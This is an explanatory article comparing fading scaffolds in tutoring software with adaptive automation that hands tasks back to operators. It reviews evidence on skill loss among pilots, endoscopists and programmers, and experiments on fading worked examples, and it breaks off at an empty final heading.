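# Fading scaffolds and adaptive automation: designs that return work to people

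## What it means to withdraw help or hand work back

Fading scaffolds and adaptive automation are two ways of designing a system to help people while leaving them some of the work. Fading scaffolds come from research on tutoring, while adaptive automation comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly research on cockpits and industrial control rooms.

An algebra program might start by showing a pupil a problem with every step worked out. In the next problem the last step is blank and the pupil fills it in, then the last two are blank, and so on until the pupil solves a whole problem alone. LearnLab's *Fading*, a short reference entry from a group of learning researchers, calls this example-to-problem fading.

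An automated system might watch an aircraft's engine gauges while the pilot steers and manages the fuel. Partway through the flight, the system could give the gauges back to the pilot for ten minutes, then take them over again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a scheme of this kind in a flight simulation in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, and people became better at monitoring the automation.

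The worked steps in the algebra software are a *scaffold*, temporary support that lets a person do a task they cannot yet do alone. *Fading* means reducing that support as the person shows they can do without it. A tutor who watches each attempt can also give *contingent help*, increasing it after a failure and reducing it after a success.

The cockpit is a case of *adaptive automation*, in which the system reassigns tasks between the machine and the person during operation. Returning the gauges to the pilot is a *hand-back*, which may last ten minutes or be permanent. Whatever starts a hand-back is its *trigger*. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues list several possible triggers in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, including a critical event in the flight, a drop in the operator's performance and a change in the operator's brain waves. If the person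 decides when tasks are reassigned, the usual term is *adaptable* automation.

### The tutoring side

The scaffolding metaphor goes back to 1976, when the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described a tutor helping 30 children, aged three to five, fit 21 blocks together into a pyramid. University of Delaware's *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists the six jobs they gave the tutor: getting the child interested, reducing the number of steps, keeping the child on the goal, pointing out where the child's work differs from the ideal, controlling frustration, and demonstrating. The algebra software above fades only two of these, the demonstrations and the reduction in steps. A tutor who keeps a discouraged four-year-old working is also giving support, and whether to withdraw that support is a separate decision.

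How does the tutor know how much help to give? Wood (2021), in *The Why?*, the text of a lecture he gave in 2002, sorted help into five levels:

- Level 1 is general encouragement or doubt ("You have a go").
- Level 2 names something specific to do or look for, such as the next biggest block.
- Level 3 adds pointing.
- Level 4 narrows the choice to two options.
- Level 5 is the tutor doing the step.

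Under the *contingent shift rule*, a tutor helps as soon as the learner is in trouble and goes up a level of help if the trouble continues. If the learner succeeds, the tutor goes down a level when next stepping in. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, built the rule into QUADRATIC, a program that taught 14- and 15-year-olds some algebra. After a level 3 hint, a pupil who made a correct move got a level 2 hint the next time, and one who asked for more help got a level 4 hint.

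Wood thought that human tutors rarely manage to follow this rule. They repeat what they have just explained in more detail, which makes it harder to follow. They have to remember how much help they gave last time and hold back while a child fumbles with something they could do in a second. Timing was a harder problem, because the rule sets how much help to give next but not how long a learner should struggle before getting any. Wood admitted that he had no general answer. In QUADRATIC, he and Heather Wood avoided the problem by letting the pupil ask for help.

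The evidence for the rule is weaker than its fame suggests. It rests heavily on a 1978 experiment by Wood, Heather Wood and David Middleton, with 32 children, eight to each style of teaching, in which the contingent group did far better than the rest. In his lecture Wood counted about 20 further studies of scaffolding and contingent tutoring and thought they supported it well. But when Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) repeated the 1978 experiment with 285 three-year-olds in *What it takes to tutor*, contingent teaching had no advantage over demonstration, verbal instruction, or alternating between the two. Sloppier tutoring doesn't explain the difference, since tutors followed their instructions about as well as in 1978 (68.9% of the time, against 70%). Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that three of the four groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the contingent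 group's result changed, and the original group was eight children who had attempted the task unusually often, so its advantage looks a lot like chance.

Smit suspects that three-year-olds may not pay attention to a shared task for long enough, and in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* she cautioned against concluding that scaffolding does not work at all. Every child in the experiment got help and then worked alone, and the groups differed in the style of the help. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that moving up and down the levels after each attempt works better than simpler teaching, at least at that age and on that task. The experiment did not test whether help should eventually stop.

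### The automation side

Designers had traditionally divided work between people and machines once, at the design stage. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists the usual policies: give each function to whichever party does it better, automate whatever a machine can do, or pick the cheapest split. At the University of Illinois, Rouse (1975), in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, contrasted this static allocation with a dynamic one. A year later, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, modelled the pilot and computer as two very different servers handling randomly arriving tasks from one queue. They argued that who takes the next task should depend on the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and the computer.

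Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, turned this into a policy. The computer acts as a backup, taking over decisions when the pilot's workload becomes excessive and giving them back when it becomes acceptable. The threshold was one other task waiting if the pilot was flying by hand, and three if the autopilot was on. This policy hands work back because the pilot has time for it again, and does not account for keeping the pilot in practice.

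Those thresholds appear in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that is much better known for its main argument. Bainbridge argues, roughly, that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates everything that can be automated. The operator keeps what is left, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But automation takes away what makes a person able to do those two jobs.

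Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which decays without use, especially the sense of how hard and when to act. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sets it oscillating. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one and can no longer tell whether the plant is misbehaving or the correction was clumsy. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more than average skill. Diagnosis suffers too, because people best recall the knowledge they use often. A sudden takeover also leaves the operator without a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.

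Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The people who supervised the first automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would never have that skill. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers found that laughable, paying for simulator practice. Her argument draws together other people's studies and is a good one, but she did not say how short the period should be and offered no trial of the idea.

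Later work applied Rouse's mechanism to Bainbridge's problem. By the time Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues wrote *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, the case for adaptive automation was that it might keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks. Those drawbacks were that pilots could lose track of the system, have difficulty returning to manual control, or fall into *complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.

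### Three aims that come apart

The difficulties Bainbridge describes require a design to help people do three different things: *acquire* a skill they have never had, *retain* a skill they already have, and *stay attentive* to a machine while it does the work. Testers measure retention as performance after a delay with the help switched off. A scheme that gives people more to do won't necessarily serve all three aims.

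In a chemical plant where automation holds a reactor at a steady temperature, the operator might be given manual control for ten minutes in every hour. This would probably improve attention, because the operator has to watch the display to hold the temperature. It would also maintain the operator's skill at making small corrections in normal running. But the most important skill may be shutting the reactor down after a pump fails, and that would fade much as before because the pump doesn't fail during those ten minutes. A new recruit on the same schedule would learn to adjust the controls but learn little about why the process behaves as it does. Two days a year in a simulator would help with the emergency shutdown but wouldn't keep anyone alert on an ordinary night shift.

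Algebra tutoring software can teach a pupil to solve equations alone by Friday, but its design includes no further practice in March.

Attentiveness may need to be split into awareness of what is going on and the ability to spot failures. Bailey and colleagues had 40 students do several flight tasks at once, including a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control. For half the students, their own brain waves triggered the switches. Each of the others got a copy of somebody else's schedule. Among students prone to complacency, those whose own brain waves triggered the switches had a better grasp of what was going on. But the researchers found no significant effect on how well anyone did the tasks, including spotting failures of the automation, so a designer who measured only awareness would have judged the system too favorably.

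### The assistance dilemma

Giving too little help can also fail. The learning researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the problem of how much help to give the *assistance dilemma*, and LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes both sides. With little help, learners have to generate the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder and waste time. With a lot of help, they get information they would never have found alone, but they may disengage or fail to form lasting memories. Miwa, Terai and colleagues (2012), in *Assistance Dilemma*, trace the conflict to two things a person can be doing at a given moment, performing and learning. A hint that helps someone solve a problem now can remove the thinking that would have helped them solve later ones.

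Wood and Wood studied 42 pupils using QUADRATIC and found that, after allowing for prior knowledge, those who waited longer before asking for help tended to learn more. This suggests that some struggle is useful. But among the pupils who started with less knowledge, those who made more errors tended to learn less (a partial correlation of −0.51), and those who asked for help rather than risk an error tended to learn more. Among the stronger pupils, errors were essentially unrelated to learning (0.04). These are correlations in two groups of about 20, and the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, so they are weak evidence. Still, they fit the basic case for fading, that the right amount of help depends on what the learner already knows and therefore changes as the learner improves.

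Koedinger and Aleven expected neither direct instruction nor discovery to win the old debate between them. They wanted researchers to separate the many dimensions of help and find the best setting for each. Besides fading worked steps, a tutor can gradually delay feedback, space practice sessions further apart, or make examples more abstract.

Bainbridge raised a similar concern about operators. If people remember best what they have had to think about, she wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from displays so clear that they hardly need to think. She speculated that the best display for a fast reaction may not be the best one for building the knowledge needed in an emergency.

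### One-way and recurring

Fading normally moves the learner towards independence. The tutor may give more help for a while after a failure, as Wood's rule requires, but if the tutoring works, the scaffold eventually disappears. Hand-back has no such end point because the automation stays, usually because it does the job better or more cheaply than the person. The disuse and boredom that made the hand-back necessary therefore begin again as soon as it is over.

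When a pupil solves three problems unaided, that is a reason to withdraw help for good. When a pilot handles ten minutes of manual control well, it shows that the skill is intact that day, but not that the pilot needs no more practice. A tutor therefore needs a rule for when to stop helping, while a control room needs a schedule for handing work back repeatedly. Each hand-back in a control room also carries risk, because people take a while to shift from monitoring to controlling and an error during that time can affect a real plant, whereas a wrong answer in an algebra exercise does little harm.

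Writers on generative AI have borrowed from both traditions. In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) describe a "fading problem" in which these systems continually adapt their support, making it hard to tell when and how to withdraw it. They want software that can distinguish finishing a task from lasting mastery. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) drew on Bainbridge in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*. They read Reddit discussions and more than 120 articles by user interface designers, who were enthusiastic about handing over repetitive work but worried about over-reliance and lost skill. This is evidence of what designers fear, but the researchers did not measure anyone's skill.

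The same person can need both fading and hand-backs. Someone who learns statistics with an AI assistant needs its help to fade during the course. If they then take a job where the same assistant does most of the analysis, they need it to hand work back for as long as anyone expects them to catch its mistakes.

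## Deciding which skills need protecting

Practice takes time when the machine could be doing the work, so few employers will pay to keep every skill a job once required. A designer can start by listing the skills in the job and asking whether someone will need each one when the machine fails, whether anyone needs it to check the machine, and how fast it decays without use.

The list of skills to protect has to be fairly detailed. Flying by hand involves several skills, including holding a heading, knowing where the aircraft is, remembering what comes next and noticing that an instrument is wrong. A pilot checking an autopilot's navigation doesn't need to touch the controls, but does need to know where the aircraft should be.

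Skills can also disappear without anyone deciding to give them up. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how this could happen. People sensibly delegate whichever task frees the most attention for harder decisions. If that is the same task every time, they stop practising one narrow skill altogether. The paper offers no sure way to prevent this.

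### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Yet the pilots flew fairly well without them. On the arrival they missed 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes, which was not significantly worse than with the autopilot on.

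The researchers then took away the computer that normally works out the route and shows the aircraft on a map. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, which none of them practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made no significant error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but often failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

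The pilots also struggled to diagnose instrument failures. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made the altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

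Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison, so they inferred the loss from the pilots' training and lack of recent practice. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that they describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills lasted well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position deteriorated. Bainbridge worried about losing both manual and cognitive skills, but these results suggest that cognitive skills fade first.

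Hand-flying skill still declines without regular practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or the time since flight school. Airlines decide who flies long-haul, so the two groups may differ in ways other than recent practice.

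The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot was more than 10 knots or 300 feet off, or when the course needle had swung all the way over. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated, so they could detect a loss of precision that was still within safe limits. A cockpit designer should therefore put protecting navigation and diagnosis ahead of protecting hand flying, however much practice each turns out to need.

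### The colonoscopy dispute

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reported a much faster decline among doctors. The 19 doctors worked at four Polish centres and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. The AI was on only some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

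In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (145 of 648). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from whatever else changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. A critic quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and no comparison group of doctors who worked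 through the same months without AI. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Johan Hulleman of Manchester University, who thought three months was a very short time to lose a skill that took 26 years to build.

Detection was also unexpectedly low with AI switched on. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI help, though that difference could be chance. If detection fell both with and without AI, the patients or the workload may be part of the explanation, but doctors who had stopped searching carefully could produce the same pattern.

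Later studies have not found the drop. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes three years of data that Okumura and colleagues collected at one centre. Unassisted detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were already good at it. But the team included developers of the AI, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The last rate was not significantly different from the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The six experienced doctors went from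 28.3% before AI to 27.2% afterwards, and the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in their odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, although that study counted adenomas rather than polyps of at least 5 mm.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The drop among the Polish doctors may therefore disappear once they stop using AI. If so, they still had the skill but were not fully using it, and extra practice might not help. They were already getting plenty of practice, since nearly half of the colonoscopies counted after the AI arrived were done without it.

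In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend a popular remedy, scheduling regular practice with the AI off. But if the Polish drop was real, alternating days with and without AI did not prevent it. In their response to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating, which seems about right. The study gives hospitals a good reason to measure unassisted detection, but does not show that unassisted detection is generally falling.

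### Skills that never form

These pilots and doctors had all learned their skills, but someone who starts out with the machine may never do so. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the entire answer if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

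The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 65%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the group without it in its summary, but the reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points, which matches 65%. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without the assistant had more errors to fix themselves, a median of three compared with one.

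Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
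| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, people who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the average programmer without the assistant. The quiz came straight after the tasks and nobody needed Trio for their job, so the experiment doesn't show what happens over months of real work. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to have a larger effect, because agents require even less from the person.

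*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. It describes this as the easiest kind of harm to fix in principle, by bringing back the practice. It is also relatively easy to detect, because the person's current performance can be compared with their earlier performance. A novice who has always worked with AI has no earlier unassisted performance to compare, and good assisted work can hide that they never learned the skill.

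The same workplace can have both problems. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila worries too about future programmers who may never understand the foundations of coding. The accountants could relearn their tasks through hand-backs, but the programmers would first need teaching, with help that fades, because a hand-back would give them a problem they have never known how to solve.

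The distinction also limits what an airline can conclude from the pilots who kept their hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce basic training. Hand-flying skills last because of this training, so the fact that they last is not evidence that an airline can cut it.

### When to let a skill go

Some skills are not worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) describes a surgeon, Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they don't need to, because surgeons can now handle many of those complications without open surgery. Satellite navigation has also eroded people's ability to find their way, and few drivers seem to mind.

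Practicing without AI can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies with a detected adenoma by about 8 percentage points. If that is right, then for every hundred colonoscopies that doctors do without AI to keep up their skills, about eight patients leave with adenomas that AI would have helped to find. The true number may be much lower. Many observational studies find no benefit from AI, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit by comparing AI with doctors whose unassisted work had already worsened from using AI.

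A skill used only to take over after a failure is, in principle, worth practising if the number of failures expected in a year, multiplied by the harm a practised person would prevent each time, exceeds the yearly cost of practice. The case for practice gets weaker as the machine becomes more reliable, unless a single failure would be catastrophic.

Chehade's example fits this reasoning, but open surgery became less necessary because surgeons got better ways to handle complications. Until then, someone still had to be able to open an abdomen, and he spoke of many complications rather than all of them. A hospital that still needs this skill might keep a few surgeons in practice and let the rest lose it, but this works only if one of those few can reach the patient in time.

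### Skills needed for checking

The usual reply is that somebody has to judge the machine's work even if nobody has to take over from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need solid knowledge of a field to intervene when automation fails, and that those who use agents for unfamiliar work may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports this. Programmers who had used AI were furthest behind on the debugging questions, which were the closest to the task of catching AI's mistakes.

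A course can protect this kind of knowledge without making students do everything by hand. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), students must themselves write one numerical integrator, a program that solves an equation in small steps. They also do exercises with planted errors and take weekly quizzes. The paper states that it has not yet shown whether this is enough practice.

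The reply is convincing for knowledge that a checker uses, but it is easily overextended to every skill in the job. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily fix syntax errors with a web search. A pilot can catch a lagging altimeter by comparing it with the one on the other side of the cockpit, which takes no manual flying skill.

It also fails when the machine is so much better than the person that human corrections do harm. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the better one was the AI. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. A checker who fixes 60 of them but wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct answers leaves 40 old errors and adds 198 new ones. Giving that checker regular practice makes sense only if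 the practice improves these numbers, or if the checker can learn when to leave the machine's answers alone.

Finally, people who know how to check don't always do it. Five of the 16 pilots said something was wrong with their altimeter but did not check another one, and all five deviated from their assigned altitude. More hand flying would probably not have helped them. They needed to practise comparing instruments when a reading looks wrong.

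## Fading worked steps and hints in tutoring software

For skills people have yet to learn, researchers have studied fading most closely in tutoring software, where a designer can choose which line of a solution to leave blank next. Most experiments used school mathematics or simple electrical circuits, because their problems divide neatly into steps.

### From a worked example to a whole problem

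Suppose pupils are learning to solve equations such as 5(x − 2) = 2x + 8. The designer starts by dividing the solution into steps that each need one skill:

1. Multiply out the bracket: 5x − 10 = 2x + 8.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: 3x − 10 = 8.
3. Add 10 to both sides: 3x = 18.
4. Divide both sides by 3: x = 6.

The first equation is a worked example, with every step filled in, and later ones leave more and more steps blank for the pupil to fill in. After each attempt, the pupil usually sees the correct line before going on, so an early mistake doesn't carry into the rest of the solution.

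In *forward fading* the first step goes blank first, and in *backward fading* the last step does:

| Equation | Pupil's steps, forward fading | Pupil's steps, backward fading |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | none |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Fourth | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Fifth | all | all |

Forward fading gives the pupil four attempts at multiplying out the bracket but only one at the final division, and backward fading does the reverse. *Optimizing Worked-Example Instruction in Electrical Engineering* (Moreno, Reisslein and Ozogul, 2009) describes a 2004 study by Renkl, Atkinson and Große in which the order made no difference overall, but students learned most about the steps they had to fill in. A designer who expects pupils to have trouble with the bracket therefore has some reason to fade forward.

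*Fixed fading* follows a schedule like this one regardless of the pupil's answers, while *adaptive fading* adjusts to them. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) used a simple adaptive rule, much like Wood's contingent shift rule but applied to steps instead of levels of help. A pupil who fills in every blank correctly gets one more blank in the next problem. After an error, the next problem shows that step and all the earlier ones already worked. Under backward fading, a pupil who gets step 3 wrong on the third equation would next see steps 1 to 3 filled in and do only the division.

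This rule uses only the result of the last problem, so it can mistake a careless slip for ignorance or a lucky guess for knowledge. Many tutoring programs instead keep a running estimate of the probability that the learner has acquired a skill, called a *mastery estimate*.

### Estimating what the pupil knows

The standard method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it, and it needs four probabilities for each skill. The values here are made up for illustration:

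- The *prior* (0.40) is the probability that the pupil has the skill before the first attempt.
- The *learning* probability, t (0.15), is the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it during an attempt.
- The *slip* probability, s (0.10), is the chance that a pupil who has the skill gets the step wrong anyway.
- The *guess* probability, g (0.20), is the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill gets the step right.

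Each answer changes the estimate in two stages. The software first works out how likely it is that the pupil already had the skill, given the answer. It then adds the chance that the pupil has just learned it. If p is the estimate before the answer:

```
After a correct answer:  q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]
After an error:          q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]
New estimate:            q + (1 − q)t
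```

For example, in a group of 100 pupils, 40 have the skill, and 36 of those answer correctly while 4 slip. Of the 60 who lack it, 12 guess correctly and 48 get it wrong. So 36 of the 48 correct answers come from pupils with the skill, which makes q 0.75. Adding the chance that a pupil lacked the skill but has just learned it (0.25 × 0.15) brings the estimate to 0.79. Of the 52 wrong answers, 4 come from pupils with the skill, so after an error q is about 0.08 and the new estimate is 0.22.

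| Answers so far | Mastery estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.79 |
| Right, right | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.22 |
| Wrong, right, right | 0.90 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.98 |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.76 |

Suppose the software blanks out a step once the estimate for its skill reaches 0.95, a customary threshold. A pupil who starts with two correct answers just reaches the threshold, while one who starts with an error needs three correct answers after it. If a pupil gets a newly blank step wrong, the estimate drops to 0.76 and the software fills the step in again. The pupil then needs two correct answers to get the blank back, because one raises the estimate only to 0.94. Each skill has its own estimate, so a pupil might be doing the division alone while still reading how to multiply out the bracket. The same estimate can control hints. A program could give a detailed hint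 at 0.40, a brief reminder at 0.79 and nothing above 0.95.

But a pupil reading a worked step gives no answers, so the software has nothing to update the estimate with. Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving*, describe a solution used in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, one of a family of programs that check each step and offer hints. The software fills in the size of an angle, and the pupil gives the reason by typing the name of a geometrical principle or picking it from a glossary. If one of two complementary angles is 60°, for example, the software supplies 30° for the other and the pupil supplies "complementary angles". Once the pupil's reasons are good enough, the software stops supplying the number.

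### The expertise reversal effect

A beginner solving an equation has to keep track of its current form, the form it should end in and which step might lead there. That leaves little attention for noticing why the steps work. A worked example supplies the steps, so the beginner can focus on why they work. But someone who can already solve the equation learns nothing new from the example and loses practice time. Researchers call it the *expertise reversal effect* when help that benefits novices hinders people who know more.

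Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, cite a 2001 study of trade apprentices learning about relay circuits. Worked examples beat problem solving at first, but the advantage disappeared as the apprentices learned more. Reisslein and Atkinson's team then looked for the effect among 185 engineering students, whom they divided by a pretest into those who knew less about circuits and those who knew more. Some students studied an example and then solved a similar problem, some did the same in the opposite order, and some had backward fading. These are their average scores, out of 12, on problems like the ones they had practised:

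| Practice | Students who knew less | Students who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Example, then problem | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Problem, then example | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Backward fading | 10.9 | 11.7 |

The students who knew less did best when the example came first, and those who knew more did best when the problem came first. This reversal was statistically significant, but it is small, partly because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. It did not appear at all on problems with an unfamiliar structure. (Moreno, Reisslein and Ozogul later wrote that backward fading had hurt the more knowledgeable students in this experiment compared with example-first practice, but the scores point the other way.)

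Fading was not the best method for either group. The researchers had predicted that it would beat example-first practice, but they found no significant difference overall. They suspected the fading had gone too fast for the weaker students, who went from a full example to a blank problem in four problems. A later experiment fits that suspicion. As Moreno and colleagues summarize it, students with little prior knowledge did best when the steps faded slowly, and those with a lot did best with fast fading or no fading.

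### Fading against simpler kinds of practice

A fading scheme takes more work to build than a plain set of examples and problems, so it should teach better, and early experiments suggested that it does. *From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Renkl, Atkinson and Maier, 2000) compared fading with the usual method, in which a learner studies a worked example and then solves a whole problem of the same kind. Learners in both groups filled in the same number of steps, so the groups differed only in how the steps were arranged.

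In the first experiment, Maier taught a physics lesson about the cost of running electrical devices to two German school classes, one of 20 pupils using backward fading and one of 15 using example-problem pairs. Two days later, the fading class scored 79% on similar problems and the other class 62%, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. On unfamiliar problems, the scores were 36% and 21%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few pupils. Maier knew which class the researchers expected to do better, and the pupils were not randomly assigned to the methods.

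In the second, better controlled experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 54 psychology students to learn probability with forward fading or with pairs. The students with fading again scored better on similar problems. They also made fewer errors while practising, which the researchers think explains their better scores. With pairs, a learner goes straight from reading a solution to producing a whole one, and may spend much of the practice making mistakes.

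The effect of fading on unfamiliar problems was less dependable. *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill, 2003) combined fading with prompts to explain the steps. In two experiments, this combination had medium to large effects on both similar and unfamiliar problems, without taking longer.

The results were worse when researchers tried backward fading with engineering students. Moreno, Reisslein and Delgoda, in *Toward a Fundamental Understanding of Worked Example Instruction*, divided 99 first-year students into five groups of about 20. Everyone saw one worked example and then practised on three circuit problems. The average scores, again out of 12, were:

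| Practice | Similar problems | Unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|
| Backward fading | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| Forward fading | 11.1 | 5.1 |
| Backward fading, with the example shown again after errors | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Solving every step, with feedback after each | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| Solving every step, with feedback at the end | 9.1 | 6.4 |

Plain backward fading came last on both tests. On similar problems, it did significantly worse than both forward fading and the version that showed the example again. Moreno and colleagues got much the same result with 232 students in 2009. On similar problems, backward fading did worse than both forward fading and having students solve every step with immediate feedback.

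The researchers attribute this result to easy material. After an introduction and one example, many students may have known enough to benefit more from solving than from reading, and backward fading makes them read the start of each problem before they can solve any of it. This would be another example of the expertise reversal effect. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results.

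I find the third row of the table more useful to a designer than the difference between forward and backward fading. The students in that row also had backward fading. The first time they got a newly blank step wrong, the software showed them the worked example again with that step highlighted and gave them a second try.

Their scores suggest that backward fading can work if some of the help returns after an error. The 2009 experiment supports this, because backward fading gave better results on both kinds of problem when the feedback included the solution to a similar problem.

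These comparisons would flatter worked examples if the alternative were simply bad practice. Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues, in *The worked-example effect*, therefore added faded examples to a Cognitive Tutor, which already gives plenty of support to pupils who solve every step. In their first experiment, pupils with the examples learned about as much as the others in less time. The team's project page, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues' *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, lists four comparisons of this kind:

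- Among 50 German pupils, faded examples saved time but made no difference to test scores.
- Among 30 more, they saved time and improved understanding of the concepts, but not procedural skill.
- Two American studies, with 45 and 62 pupils, found no difference in either scores or time.

In a classroom study of 104 pupils, replacing the tutor's written hints with worked examples also made no difference. Fading seems to add much less when the software already corrects every step.

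### Adapting the fading to the pupil

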